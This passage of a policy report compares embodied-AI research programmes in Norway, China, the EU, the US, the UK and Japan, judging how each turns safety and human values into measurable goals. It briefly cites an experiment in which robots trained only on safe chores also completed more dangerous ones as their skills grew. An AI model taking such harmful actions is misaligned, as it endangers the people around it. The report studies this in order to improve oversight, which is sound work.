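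Most of the planned robots would work in maritime operations, oil and gas, fish farming and renewable energy rather than in homes. The values at stake there are mainly safety, employment and the environment. The Research Council of Norway also lists defence as an area of application, and the partners include the country's defence research institute and the arms manufacturer Kongsberg. A search robot that finds a missing hiker could use much the same perception to find an enemy soldier, so WP10 will have to consider how the robots are used as well as how they behave towards people.

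Of the other five centres, one studies trustworthy AI and another studies sustainable, risk-averse and ethical AI. The University of Oslo and NTNU also take part in the second. Norway is spending a good deal on values in AI, but mostly in centres that don't build robots. The money would do more for embodied AI if, for example, a fairness researcher from one centre tested whether another centre's rescue drones detect dark-skinned people as reliably as light-skinned people.

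### China sets numbers for capability

Embodied AI is a high political priority in China. Hao, Tang and Zheng (2026), in *具身智能的关键挑战和技术*, note that the government first named it an industry of the future in its 2025 annual work report. In its guidance on humanoid robots, the industry ministry calls them a new high ground of technological competition. These phrases express economic aims and don't address how a robot should treat people.

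The article grew out of a forum of the National Natural Science Foundation of China, which funds basic research. Hao and colleagues identify three main obstacles: too little good data, models that don't generalise, and slow training and operation. They report that most leading vision-language-action models produce 3 to 15 decisions a second, while precise control needs 100 or more. They also want a common set of tasks and measurements for comparing models. Their list of challenges doesn't include human values, so a common test based on it would measure how fast a robot folds shirts but not whether it respects its owner's privacy.

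One of the foundation's programmes addresses weaknesses in AI that indirectly affect how well robots follow human values. *可解释、可通用的下一代人工智能方法重大研究计划 2026 年度项目指南* (2026), its funding guide for explainable and general AI methods, describes current deep learning as fragile, hard to interpret and too dependent on data. The foundation hopes to fix this partly by combining rules with learning. An explainable robot could tell a resident why it entered her room, and a less fragile one would notice her in dim light. But the programme covers AI in general, especially its use in science, and a resident could understand an explanation such as "the bedroom route was faster" and still find it unacceptable.

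China's national key research and development programme is more applied. The draft call for its 2024 robot projects, *智能机器人”重点专项 2024年度项目申报指南建议*, sets exact targets. One topic is a flexible robot that clings to underwater structures and checks them for damage. Its sensors must survive being stretched by 500%. The robot must fit through a gap of less than 1 centimetre, crawl at 0.5 centimetres a second or faster, and attach or detach within 1 second. The team must also apply for at least five patents.

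Another topic in the same draft covers groups of robots that explore unknown terrain together, for uses such as search and rescue or counter-terrorism. It calls for "safe and trustworthy" methods of embodied AI. Whether a robot is trustworthy depends on who has to trust it. An operator needs it to follow instructions and not break down, while a bystander in a counter-terrorism operation also needs it to tell a frightened civilian from a gunman.

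The China Computer Federation, a professional society, has given more attention to ethics. It invited more than 20 specialists from universities and industry to the workshop that 陆 and colleagues report on, and they called for research to consider legal, ethical and moral questions as well as technical ones. They start with the security risk that attackers could exploit a robot's hardware, software, algorithms or data, endangering people's safety and privacy. This leaves out the most common case in a home, where a robot invades someone's privacy while doing what its owner asked, with no attacker involved. The federation's report can influence what researchers propose, but it doesn't provide funding for robots.

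### Programmes that study values directly

The European Union's VALAWAI project studies which values matter around robots and how a machine could take them into account. Its researchers identified 26 recurring concerns and grouped them under eight values, including privacy, autonomy, dignity and connectedness. The concerns include robots replacing human contact, people becoming attached to robot companions, and marginalised groups feeling that nobody designed the robot with them in mind.

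Related work combined a review of research on human-robot interaction with expert focus groups and produced a web tool that points designers to the values their robot may affect. Its makers tested it in a pilot study. A designer of the laundry robot could use it to discover that connectedness also matters, because the neighbour who carries an elderly owner's basket upstairs may be the owner's only visitor of the day. Identifying such a value is useful, but it comes well before building a robot that acts on it.

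VALAWAI's design for the robot's internal workings draws on global workspace theory, an account of the brain in which specialised processes share information through a common "workspace". The researchers envisage a network of computing modules that communicate in a similar way. In principle, a module that detected a privacy problem could alert the modules that plan the route. The researchers acknowledge that giving a robot the necessary understanding of context and keeping up with changing values are both hard. The EU also funds work on safety in a more conventional sense, such as the RoboSAPIENS project.

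In the United States, the military research agency DARPA runs a programme called ASIMOV, which is unrelated to Google DeepMind's benchmark of the same name. It aims to measure how ethically difficult a military use of autonomy would be and how ready a system is for it. Rating the situation as well as the machine would also be useful for civilian robots. For example, carrying laundry through an empty flat is easier than carrying it through a shared house with a night-shift worker and a toddler, so a robot that had been tested only in the flat would not yet be ready for the house.

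The values themselves are harder to transfer from armed forces to families. DARPA's programme refers to military values, which are defined by commanders, rules of engagement and the law of war, and a family has none of these. The lodger and the owner may never have discussed what the robot is allowed to do, and neither can command the other.

DARPA's SAFRON programme looks for ways to be confident that robots controlled by foundation models will behave as people direct and intend. That would be valuable in homes as well as on battlefields, but it is closer to following instructions than to following values. For example, an owner could still use a robot that reliably did what they intended to spy on a lodger.

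The United Kingdom's Trustworthy Autonomous Systems programme took a broader approach, researching trust, responsibility and governance alongside technical topics such as resilience and verification. Lawyers and social scientists therefore led their own research without waiting for engineers to consult them. The drawback of "trustworthy" as a goal is that it depends on who has to trust the system, which for a home robot should include guests.

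### Capability goals are easier to find than value goals

The Chinese draft contains the most precise capability goals, including the width of the gap that a robot must fit through. In Norway, NTNU devotes one work package to defining measures of "physical intelligence and agility" for navigation and manipulation, and another to field tests, but it describes the ethics package in a single sentence with no measures. The centre's internal plans for the five-year programme may well contain ethics measures, but the public description includes only capability measures.

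The Japanese case is less clear. JST sets no numerical targets for either capability or values. It asks CREST applicants to state their goals for the full five and a half years and their milestones after three, in as much detail as possible, and it may introduce common benchmarks. A team could include a goal about privacy but would gain little from it, because the selection criteria emphasise fundamental solutions to technical problems and ambition to go beyond existing technology.

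Suppose two teams report after three years. The first team's laundry robot completes 90% of its deliveries in unfamiliar homes, but the team hasn't counted how often it walks in on people. The second team's robot completes 85% and has made 300 trips past occupied bedrooms without going in. A reviewer who compares only the delivery rates will prefer the first robot, and the second team will conclude that its work on those 300 trips was wasted.

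One reason to develop capability first, as current programmes do, is that a robot must be able to carry a basket before it can carry one considerately. But in the experiment with safe and dangerous chores described earlier, robots trained only on safe tasks also completed more of the dangerous ones as their skills improved. A programme that waits until its robots are skilful will discover such problems late, when they are more dangerous and more expensive to fix.

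A number for dignity could also be meaningless, or teams could optimise the number and forget about dignity. These are good arguments against a single "value score", but much weaker ones against counting specific events, such as entries into occupied rooms, recordings made without consent, or residents' objections that the robot ignored. These counts would leave out a lot, as speed does when it is used to evaluate a crawling robot.

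Competitions may offer the cheapest way to start. JST criticises existing robot contests for rewarding short demonstrations in controlled spaces. It wants contests to also score long periods of operation, maintenance and running costs, and to take account of social concerns. It suggests using RoboCup@Home, an existing contest for household robots, to help evaluate projects in its new basic research programme. The organisers could put an actor in one of the beds without telling the robots, and deduct points from any robot that entered the bedroom. JST also notes that the EU's Horizon 2020 programme used robot contests to develop benchmarks and funded work on responsible research under the same support scheme, so a funder can organise both together.

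The table compares how each programme brings in human values and which goals it makes measurable. The entries reflect public descriptions.

| Programme | Funder | How values enter | Measurable goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| CREST, including RAISE | Japan (JST) | "Safely" and "social acceptability" | Teams set their own milestones |
| PRESTO | Japan (JST) | Data privacy and security as research topics | None set in the call |
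| Moonshot Goal 3 | Japan (Cabinet Office) | Robots that live alongside people | A target date of 2050 |
| Norwegian Centre for Embodied AI | Research Council of Norway | A separate ethics work package | Physical intelligence and agility |
| Key robot projects, 2024 draft | China | "Safe and trustworthy" methods in one topic | Exact technical targets in another topic |
| VALAWAI | European Union | The main research question | No numerical target in its stated aims |
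| ASIMOV | United States (DARPA) | The main research question, for military values | Ethical difficulty and readiness |
| Trustworthy Autonomous Systems | United Kingdom | Trust, responsibility and governance as research topics | No single measure of values |
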